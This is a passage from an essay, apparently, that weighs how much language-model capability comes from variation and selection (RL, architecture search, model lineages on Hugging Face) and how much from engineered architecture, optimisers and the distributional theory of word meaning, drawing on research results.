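The training a model receives just before reinforcement learning also affects the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training from the same pretraining snapshot. When the model first trained on worked solutions to the questions, reinforcement learning improved its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but did little for its chance of solving a question at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). When reinforcement learning came directly after pretraining, both measures rose. The proposed explanation is that a model that has already seen the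 solutions refines them and is less likely to search for others.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites evidence that base and trained models give almost the same probabilities at most token positions. On this view, training changes the model's choices at a few points and never introduces a token that the base model would not have considered. Training can still produce whole solutions that the base model would practically never write, because improvements at each step multiply. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30 per cent of the time, it will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its case for new abilities on this kind of improvement in solvable sub-tasks.

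The dispute then becomes whether models can learn to combine the steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, the arithmetic game from the evolution strategies experiments, and recorded the structure of each solution. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with and use structures absent from training. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at some of the nested ones.

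Two other experiments were less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. If earlier training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the models could do the separate parts.

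These results suggest that a short run of reinforcement learning on questions the model sometimes gets right mostly amplifies abilities it already has. They also suggest that reinforcement learning can add more when the questions are harder and earlier training has given the model something to build on. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and leading developers may run reinforcement learning for far longer.

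Reinforcement learning can amplify existing behaviour and still count as selection, since natural selection can't favour a trait that no animal has either. Natural selection produces new traits because each generation varies around what the last one left behind, and in reinforcement learning the next batch of answers likewise comes from an already altered model. Unlike natural selection, reinforcement learning starts with very good material, because the first answers come from a network trained on trillions of tokens of human text.

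### How engineers arrived at the transformer

A developer who picks the number of layers and the form of attention is also choosing among variants, many of which other people tried and rejected. Nielson and Elton claim that all AI algorithms are developed through variation and selection. They draw on Popper, who thought that scientists guess at solutions and keep those that survive attempts to refute them. Nielson and Elton let variants arise by any means, so a design that follows from a good theory still counts as a variant. How much credit engineers deserve depends partly on whether they had a reason to expect a change to work or found out by trying it.

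The history of the transformer includes both deliberate design and selection among variants. Attention, the mechanism at its center, was designed to fix a suspected problem. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation programs in which one network turned a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network produced the translation from that list. They suspected that the list was too small for long sentences, so they let the second network use all the words of the original, with training determining how much weight to give each one.

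Vaswani's team went further in 2017 and removed the part of the network that read words one after another, so that processors could work on all positions in a text at once and information could pass between distant words in a single step. They also had a mathematical argument for scaling the attention scores. Attention scores a pair of positions by multiplying two lists of d numbers item by item and adding the products. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has variance d. With d = 64, typical scores are around 8. Softmax would give a position with a score of 8 nearly 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0, and gradients become tiny when one position takes nearly all the weight. The team therefore divided the scores by √d, which brings typical scores to about 1.

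The other settings had no comparable argument behind them. The 2017 paper includes an ablation table, which lists the scores of versions of the model that differ in one respect. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The versions with one head and with 32 both did worse than the version with eight. Two ways of encoding each word's position in the sentence worked about equally well. The table justifies the choices after the fact, as a breeder's records might, but doesn't explain why eight heads are better than 32.

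The explanation for a design change has sometimes come after the change. The original transformer added each layer's output to its input, then normalised the result, bringing the numbers to a standard scale. In 2019 OpenAI moved normalisation to the start of each block in GPT-2. A year later Ruibin Xiong and colleagues explained mathematically why the original order made gradients large at the start of training and the new order did not.

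Sometimes a change came with no explanation of why it worked. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, altered the part of each layer that processes every position separately. In his versions the network makes two sets of numbers from the same input, passes one set through a simple function, and multiplies the two together. He tried several functions, and the best versions predicted text better than the standard design. Shazeer wrote that he attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". One of his variants, SwiGLU, later became common, and Meta's Llama models and the Olmo models use it.

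Failed changes are also less visible than successful ones. When Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many proposed modifications of the transformer in a single system in 2021, most made little difference. The ready-made architecture that developers now use is what remained after many researchers proposed changes and others dropped most of them.

This weakens Idem's claim that people built the architecture with a fairly clear idea of what they were doing. The claim fits attention and the division by √d, but not the number of heads or SwiGLU. Engineers still did the trial and error, though. They thought of the candidates, built them and decided which test they had to pass. Their position was at least as good as a dog breeder's, and often better, because they could write a new variant directly instead of waiting for one to be born.

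### Automatic searches for architectures

A computer can do some of the comparing and selecting. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google ran the search that produced the Evolved Transformer. The search began with a population of architectures that included the human-designed transformer. The program repeatedly drew a small sample from the population, took the best member as a parent and made a mutated copy of it. It also removed weak members. To save computation, it trained poor candidates only briefly and promising ones for longer.

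This search meets Lewontin's three conditions. The architectures vary, the better ones leave more copies, and each copy resembles its parent. The selection is artificial, because the researchers chose translation quality as the standard and supplied the components that mutations could use. Gradient descent still set the parameters of every candidate, and those individual training runs involved no selection. Most later language models, however, kept to the transformer that people had designed.

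Random mutation works especially poorly on computer programs because a random change to a line of code usually breaks it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that Python code is hard to evolve, and that its numerical settings are too few and too brittle to make up for this. Language models can get around this problem by proposing changes that leave the program able to run.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model suggests edits to a program, automatic tests score the new versions, and the system keeps good ones as examples for later suggestions. It found a faster way to carry out a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by about 1 per cent. This changed how the processors did the calculation, but not the models' architecture. Later that year, Yixiu Liu and colleagues applied a similar loop to architectures,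 using language models to propose, program and test new forms of attention in small networks.

These systems rely less on selection than the 2019 search did, and more on the quality of their proposals. A language model trained on the research literature draws on what people have already found out instead of varying a program blindly, so part of the credit for its discoveries belongs to them. In AlphaEvolve, people also supply the tests.

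### Families of released models

Once developers publish a model's parameters, other people can copy and alter it. The blog post *Darwin's LLMs* applies Lewontin's conditions to these models and argues that natural selection is shaping AI whatever the leading companies intend. It borrows Richard Dawkins's term "replicator", which covers anything that gets copied, alive or not, and so includes a file of parameters.

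In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Many records list the model that the developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a compressed version that stores each parameter with less precision, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. Occasionally a developer merges two models, which gives the child two parents.

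One family tree of models begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by treating each one's published description, including its licence, languages, task and other labels, as its DNA. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, which suggests something like heredity. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If every child changed one trait in ten at random, it would share about 90 per cent of its traits with its parent but only about 81 per cent with a sibling. For siblings to be more alike, they must have changed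 in the same ways.

Changes in individual traits show the same tendency. About 15 per cent of fine-tuned models and other derivatives had a different licence from their parent. The researchers found that the best single ordering of licences, from early to late in a line of descent, fitted 84 per cent of these changes, with restrictive company licences early and permissive ones late. Some developers seem to have dropped conditions that the original licence required them to pass on. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parent's.

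A model's published description is a poor substitute for DNA because it contains little information about what the parameters do. About 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that fine-tuning software wrote it. Two sibling models may therefore look alike only because their developers used the same software.

The drift in licences belongs to the second term of Price's equation, biased inheritance, so it is also not evidence of selection. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to show that models with a certain trait have more descendants because of it. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that market demand and developers' habits explain the trends.

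Distillation, in which one model trains on answers that another wrote, complicates the family trees further. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the versions trained with reinforcement learning, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. It had started with its base model's parameters and learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This has no close counterpart in animals, except in people, who also learn from others besides their parents.

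### Who selects among released models

Several groups of people decide which models leave descendants, and they want different things. Fine-tuners look for a base that suits their task and that they can afford to run. Ordinary users may affect how much money a model brings in without copying it. On Hugging Face, the most downloaded model at the time of the study was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. Being useful and having many children are therefore different kinds of success, and only the second is reproductive success in a biologist's sense.

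Companies that keep their parameters private make the equivalent decisions internally. Their staff choose which experimental versions to release, develop further or withdraw. When they deliberately use test scores to choose, the process is artificial selection.

Charles Darwin also described a less deliberate kind of selection, which he called unconscious selection. People who kept their best dogs and bred from them changed the breed over time without meaning to. Much of the selection among released models may be like this. A developer who picks a convenient base model only wants to finish a project, but thousands of such choices determine which lineages continue. *Darwin's LLMs* is right that the overall result may be one that nobody intended, but that doesn't mean the choices happen without people.

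Released models also change the conditions in which later models develop. Dalla Riva points out that the text models write ends up in the training data of later models, and the code they write becomes part of the software that later models have to deal with. He compares this to niche construction, the biologists' term for organisms changing the environment they live in, as beavers do when they build a dam and live in the pond it creates.

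People or their software still do the copying, which is one of the clearest differences from life. *Self-Replicating Language Models* explores what would happen if models copied themselves. Its models are tiny networks that reproduce the text of their own program, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. That provides variation and heredity, but the first such model already copied itself too well for selection to improve it noticeably, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. Even in this experiment, a large commercial language model had written the original programs.

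Wright also counts competition among finished models as evolution, but when Mounk raised it, Wright returned to the training run. Competition among models is the better candidate for evolution, because released models form a real population in which some have many descendants and most have none. But at nearly every branch of the family tree, a person chose the parent and decided what to change, which makes it harder to say that nobody designed the result.

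## How much of the result comes from the architecture?

Idem thinks the people who built the architecture deserve much of the credit for what language models can do. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by changing one element of training and holding the others fixed. Some trained different architectures on the same text, while others kept the architecture and replaced gradient descent with random guessing.

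### An older network on the same text

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed-length list of numbers. The most widely used kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Some of its parameters control how much of the list to keep and how much to overwrite at each token. In a transformer, the computation at each position can use information from earlier positions directly.

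Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs on C4, a large collection of web pages, using the same tokenizer. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, then compared how many arithmetic operations each needed to reach a given loss.

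The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. Both kinds of model were still weak at a loss of 4.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1.2 per cent.

The gap widened because the two networks improved at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each,

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

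where C is the number of operations. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted curves.

| Network | A | α | Loss at 10¹⁶ operations | Loss at 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with current parts | 86.2 | 0.093 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Transformer with older parts | 74.9 | 0.089 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
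| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Ten times as much computation divides the removable part of the loss by 10^0.093, or 1.24, for the current transformer, but by only 1.17 for the LSTM. To match the transformer's improvement, the LSTM would need 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much computation. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation therefore multiplies the ratio of the computation the LSTM needs to the computation the transformer needs by about 2.4.

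The middle row shows what happened when the researchers reversed four later changes to the transformer: its activation function, its normalisation, its way of encoding word positions and its learning-rate schedule. The value of α hardly moved, so these changes seem to save about the same proportion of computation at any scale. In tests of one change at a time, the savings appeared to multiply to a factor of 3.55. Reversing all four at once increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33 on the fitted curves, or 2.7 when the team compared individual training runs.

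The LSTM still learned from the same text with the same objective. If its curve continued, it would eventually reach any loss above 1.9, but with much more compute. This suggests that the transformer's main contribution was to reduce the compute needed to reach a low loss. The experiment doesn't show whether an LSTM with the same loss would have the same abilities. The texts were only 128 tokens long, so the experiment also provides little evidence about long documents, where the LSTM's fixed-size memory should be a bigger handicap.

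### Why the transformer's share grows with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had cut the computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team wanted to find out which inventions were responsible. The small improvements they tested fell far short of that figure, so they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the computation used to train a notable model in 2023. This gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times.

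| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The logarithm of 352 is about 72 per cent of the logarithm of 3,360. The last row includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The researchers took that factor from earlier studies instead of measuring it.

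The second row isn't about architecture. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into size. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. They described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

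loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more. At the 2023 budget, the two recommendations lead to very different models:

| Recommendation | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Hoffmann (2022) | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

With Hoffmann's balance, a developer could reach the higher loss of 2.22 with about 27 per cent of the budget, which gives the factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁹ operations, the same formula gives almost no difference between the two recommendations. Kaplan's team had worked with small models, and the mistake mattered much only when developers trained larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues caution that they don't know which developers followed Kaplan's advice.

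How much of the progress came from the transformer therefore depends on how much computation is used for training. The total gain is about 3,360-fold at the 2023 budget, but Gundlach's team puts it at perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations. Someone training tiny models on one processor would have gained relatively little from a decade of research. The architecture accounts for a large share of the gain at large budgets partly because other people paid for enough computation to use it.

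The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach's projection, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series stays twice as efficient, so it shows no progress. A historian who wants to credit recent engineers would get opposite answers from these two baselines, although neither is wrong.

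The large numbers are much less certain than the small ones. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curve by a factor of more than 60,000. When the researchers varied the difference between the two values of α by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain.

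The LSTM may also have had worse settings. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for better settings could narrow the gap.

Even so, economists have started to build on the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress in algorithms has favoured large scales. It then explores an extreme model in which a better algorithm raises a system's capabilities only if there is enough computation to use it. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is not settled, because estimating it requires extrapolating the curves a long way.

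### Newer rivals to the transformer

The LSTM in these experiments was a standard design from before the transformer. Gundlach's team deliberately left out later recurrent networks, such as xLSTM, introduced in 2024. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether attention is better than recurrence in general.

More recent work suggests that the gap can close. In 2025 Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, with transformers at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and reported that xLSTM had a lower loss for the same training computation. The RWKV-7 models that Sarkar's team trained with evolution strategies are also recurrent.

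Other developers combine the two approaches. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. Only one in four of its attention layers uses full attention, which lets every position draw on all earlier ones. The other three compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does. Moonshot reported that this hybrid did better than a version with full attention in every layer when it trained both the same way.

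In both cases, the people who made the comparison had also designed the new architecture, so they had an interest in its success. But if their results hold up, a language model can be competitively efficient without attention, the mechanism that Vaswani's team put at the center of the transformer. That would reduce the credit due to attention but not to architecture in general, because the newer networks are also carefully designed and share many of the transformer's other parts.

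### What a network favours before training

A network with a low loss on its training data is useful only if it also does well on examples it hasn't seen, which researchers call generalisation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in a training set random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled a ship. Standard networks still learned the assigned label of every training photograph. They did this by memorising the labels, and they did no better than chance on new photographs.

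The same networks generalise well when the labels are genuine. They could memorise those labels too, and part of the reason they usually learn something more useful is their inductive bias, the tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

A very small network shows where such a preference can come from. It has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the two weights and the constant can each be only −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 possible settings. They are distributed very unevenly:

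| What the network computes | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven other functions | 1 each |
| Three remaining functions | 0 |

Now suppose the training data shows that the output should be 0 when neither or only one of the inputs is 1, but doesn't cover the case where both are 1. Thirteen of the 27 settings fit this data. Twelve of them give 0 in the missing case, and one gives 1. A setting picked at random from the thirteen would very likely predict 0, although the data supports both answers equally.

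This preference comes from the network's design, before any training. It helps if the right answer is 0 and hurts if the right answer is 1, so an inductive bias is good only for data that suits it.

Large networks have the same kind of unevenness. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) studied networks with random weights and no training. Most computed functions of a characteristic level of complexity, which was often low. A function is simple in this sense if, for example, its output changes smoothly as the input changes. If every function were equally likely, nearly all of these networks would compute something close to random noise.

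Teney's team also found that neural networks' preference for simple functions depended on components that engineers had chosen, such as the activation function and normalisation used in each layer. With different components, networks with random weights could favour complicated functions. When Mingard and colleagues pushed networks into a more chaotic regime in 2025, the preference for simplicity also weakened, and the trained networks generalised less well.

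These findings support Idem's position better than his own example of edge filters does. Designers influence what a network is likely to learn even if they never set a parameter directly. But few of them chose these components with that effect in mind. The components became popular mainly because they made training faster and more stable, and researchers measured the preference for simplicity only later.

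The preference is also very general. A transformer with random weights may favour simple functions, but it contains no information about English, and its architecture alone can't make it assign "harbour" a higher probability than "wind" as a ship's destination.

### Training by guessing

If the architecture already favours good solutions, gradient descent may not be needed to find them. In an earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at a particular function with the probability that a random network computes that function, counting only random networks that fit the training data. They did this for a range of standard networks and datasets. In the small example above, the second probability is 12 in 13 for "always 0".

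The two probabilities matched closely, so the functions gradient descent usually found were mostly ones that random sampling would also have found. The study concluded that SGD is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias". Critics pointed out that its estimates for random networks relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided that approximation by literally guessing. Their procedure, "guess and check", has three steps:

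1. Draw every parameter at random from the numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Test the network on the training examples.
3. If it classifies all of them correctly, keep it. Otherwise throw it away and start again.

Chiang and colleagues used a small image network called LeNet, with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two kinds of image. The training sets had between 2 and 32 examples. A network of this size can fit that many examples perfectly and still get all of 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training set did not guarantee that a network would generalise. Yet networks whose parameters were guessed were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD. They proposed that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones, an idea others now call the volume hypothesis.

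They compared each guessed network only with trained networks that had a similar loss, after correcting for the size of the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a second problem. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for SGD. They produce extreme scores, so as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, it gives the correct labels probabilities close to 1. The gradient then almost vanishes and training stalls while some examples are still close to the decision boundary.

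Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

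So the architecture accounted for a good deal of the accuracy in this experiment, since a coin toss would have scored 50 per cent. But SGD made far fewer mistakes than guessing did, and it consistently found better networks than a typical one that fitted the data.

### Does the gap close with more data?

Nobody can settle the matter by guessing when the training sets are larger. If a network behaved like a random function, the chance of labelling 16 examples correctly with two classes would be 1 in 65,536. For 32 examples it would be about 1 in 4.3 billion, and for 600 examples with ten classes it would be 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Networks have better odds because they favour simple functions, but the number of guesses needed still grows very quickly.

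Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from physics to estimate what guessing would find without actually guessing. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1. A program moved from one network to another by flipping usually three to nine weights at a time. It steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often, so that it also reached the rare ones. The program calculated how many networks had each combination from the amount of steering needed.

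They could then find the most common test accuracy among the networks that got every training example right. The table compares this with the accuracy from gradient descent for their basic network, which had about 76,000 parameters and sorted images into ten classes.

| Training examples | Digits: random (%) | Digits: gradient descent (%) | Clothing: random (%) | Clothing: gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
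| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With more data, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on the digits, and from 27 to 9 on the clothing. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues, who used far more data and another technique from physics, had found that typical networks that fit the data often generalise as well as trained ones.

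The digit results support the volume hypothesis less if we count mistakes. With 30 examples, the random networks made about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made about 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. So whether the gap is closing depends partly on how we measure it.

More data reduces the gap because it rules out more networks. With few examples, the networks that fit them vary widely in quality, so it matters a great deal which one the training method finds. With more examples, the networks that fit become more alike, and some of the credit that seemed to belong to gradient descent belongs instead to the architecture and the data together.

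Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer a mathematical explanation for why typical networks might generalise. Suppose that a small network with w units per layer and d layers could solve the task, and that we draw a much larger one, with width W and depth D, at random from those that fit n training examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that its error rate is, with high probability, at most about

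w × d × W × D / n.

If the small network is 10 units wide with 3 layers and the large one is 1,000 units wide with 30 layers, the top of this fraction is 900,000. A conventional bound would depend on at least the large network's parameter count, which is about 29 million. The improvement is possible because a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways. Once some of the large network's units have no effect on the output, their other weights can take almost any value. Similarly, if the constant in the small example above is −1, eight of the nine pairs of weights make the network output 0 every time.

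The theorem holds for a training method that Madhow and Wang call the "dumbest possible" and that nobody could run in practice. It also requires that a fairly small network can solve the task. Such a network exists for recognising digits, but no one knows how small a network could be and still write good English.

Even for 600 images, one of Pakman's estimation runs lasted 645 hours on a network with about 152,000 parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random function would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of predicting just ten tokens correctly. So for language models, gradient descent deserves credit at least for making the search possible. The image experiments suggest that the architecture deserves part of the credit for generalisation, but they are too small to show how large that part is in a model like Olmo 3.

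### How the optimiser changes the solution

Several experiments indicate that the training method affects which solution the network reaches. This suggests that gradient descent deserves more credit than it would if it were only a fast way to reach the same solution as any other method.

*On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) compares two ways of fitting a large network to the same training data. In the first, the researchers left all the layers except the last at their random starting values and calculated the last layer's weights directly by solving a set of equations. In the second, they trained the whole network with SGD. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the first generalised badly and the second well. The architecture was identical, so the difference came from how the researchers set the weights.

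The order in which gradient descent learns may be part of the explanation. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) presents evidence that a network first resembles a simple classifier, such as one that separates two groups with a straight line. The network becomes more complicated as it fits the remaining examples, but it tends to keep what the simple classifier got right. A guessed network doesn't go through these stages, because it either fits the training examples immediately or never does.

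The effect also depends on the network's shape. When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, those trained with SGD generalised better while the guessed ones stayed about the same, so they concluded that the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth made both kinds generalise worse in much the same way, so they attributed that effect to the architecture.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in a simplified problem called matrix factorisation, guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. This was the first proof that guessing can generalise worse than gradient descent. In Pakman's experiments, by contrast, the wider networks did better than the basic ones even under random sampling. How much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute evidently depends on the type of network.

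The differences among ordinary optimisers are easy to exaggerate. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 13 methods of training the same image network, two of which don't use gradients. The results differed somewhat, but every trained network generalised far better than a linear model. According to the paper, this suggests that much of the tendency to find good solutions comes from the shape of the loss, which the architecture helps to determine.

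For language models, most comparisons measure speed. In Gundlach's experiments, a small transformer trained with SGD needed 1.67 times as much computation as one trained with a version of Adam, and this ratio seemed to stay about the same at larger sizes. This ratio compares how quickly the two methods reduce the loss, but two models with the same loss may still have learned different things. For example, in 2025 Shuche Wang and colleagues found that small transformers trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learned facts that were rare in the training data better than transformers trained with Adam did.

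Engineers choose the optimiser too, so giving it more credit doesn't take credit away from people, but it does make it harder to credit the architecture alone. The blog post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* argues that in general it should be impossible to train networks this large with a method as crude as SGD. According to the post, it works because much of the effort in deep learning goes into adjusting the architecture and other settings until training succeeds. An architecture that gradient descent couldn't train would never have become popular, however good its best possible parameters were. Guess-and-check experiments therefore test architectures that were developed for a different training method.

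## Did training discover word meaning, or did the objective and the data fix it?

Wright and Idem disagree most directly about the meanings of words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which usually starts random. By the end of training, words with related meanings have similar lists. In *The God Test*, Wright calls this "amazing" and says the machine found the link between words and meanings "on its own". He told Mounk that the model receives only "gibberish symbols" and that nobody tells it what they mean.

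Idem replies that researchers had been building systems to do exactly this for decades, though he grants that nobody chose the numbers. The two agree that people didn't supply the answer but disagree about whether people had designed the search for it.

### Meaning as a list of numbers

The idea came from linguistics. In 1950 Martin Joos defined the linguistic meaning of a word, or part of a word, by how likely it is to occur with each of the others. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings occur in different contexts. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in nearly the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. In 1957 J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis.

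Also in 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described each word with a list of numbers, which they got by asking people to rate the word on scales such as good to bad or strong to weak. Later researchers combined the two ideas and calculated the lists from text.

Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, was meant to help people search documents, so that a search for "car" would also find pages that mention only "automobile". The program counts how often each word occurs in each document and puts the counts in a table. It then compresses each word's row to a few hundred numbers using standard algebra, without a neural network or gradient descent. Words that occur in similar documents get similar lists of numbers. In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais applied the method to an encyclopedia and tested the result on synonym questions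 from an English test for applicants to American universities from non-English-speaking countries. It got about 64 per cent right, roughly the average for those applicants.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input, so the input didn't show anyone's nationality or generation. But the information had to pass through a layer of only six units, and after training some of those units distinguished nationality, others generation, and others the branch of the family. Hinton had made the layer narrow to force the network to find useful features, but he hadn't specified which ones.

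Yoshua Bengio and colleagues brought the method to ordinary text in 2003. Their network learned a list of numbers for each word while it was trained to predict the next word. Most sentences such a network is given are new to it, so the team wanted it to recognise that a sentence about a dog running in a room resembles one about a cat walking in a bedroom. That works if "dog" and "cat" have similar lists, and the team explained in advance why training should make them similar.

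In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a much simpler and faster program that trains on the words around each word. The blog post *10 Years of word2vec* observes that researchers then cited the word2vec papers and neglected the earlier work those papers built on. Wright also overlooks earlier work when he writes that people didn't tell the machine to use its numbers for meaning. Bengio had designed a next-word predictor to do that twenty years before GPT-4.

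### What word2vec computes

People can hope that a program will represent meaning without knowing what it will produce. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg pointed out in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that people used word2vec widely but knew very little about the quantity it optimised. The paper then worked out that quantity for one common version of word2vec.

This version gives every word two lists of numbers, w for when it is the word in question and c for when it is a neighbour, or context. To score a pair, the program multiplies the word's w by the neighbour's c item by item and adds the results, which gives w·c. For each real pair taken from the text, it makes k fake pairs by choosing neighbours at random, with common words more likely to be chosen. It converts each score into a probability that the pair is real, 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), and gradient descent adjusts the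 lists to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

Suppose that "ship" and "harbour" would occur near each other 100 times in a text by chance but actually do so 800 times. With k = 5, the program will also generate this pair about 500 times as a fake. Of the 1,300 occurrences it sees, 800 are real, so the best probability it can give is 800/1,300, or 0.615. The score that produces this probability is the natural logarithm of 800/500, which is 0.47.

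Levy and Goldberg's general result is that, if the lists are long enough, the best score for every pair is

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. Linguists used it to measure word associations long before word2vec. "Ship" and "harbour" occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is ln 8, or 2.08. Subtracting ln 5, or 1.61, gives 0.47 again.

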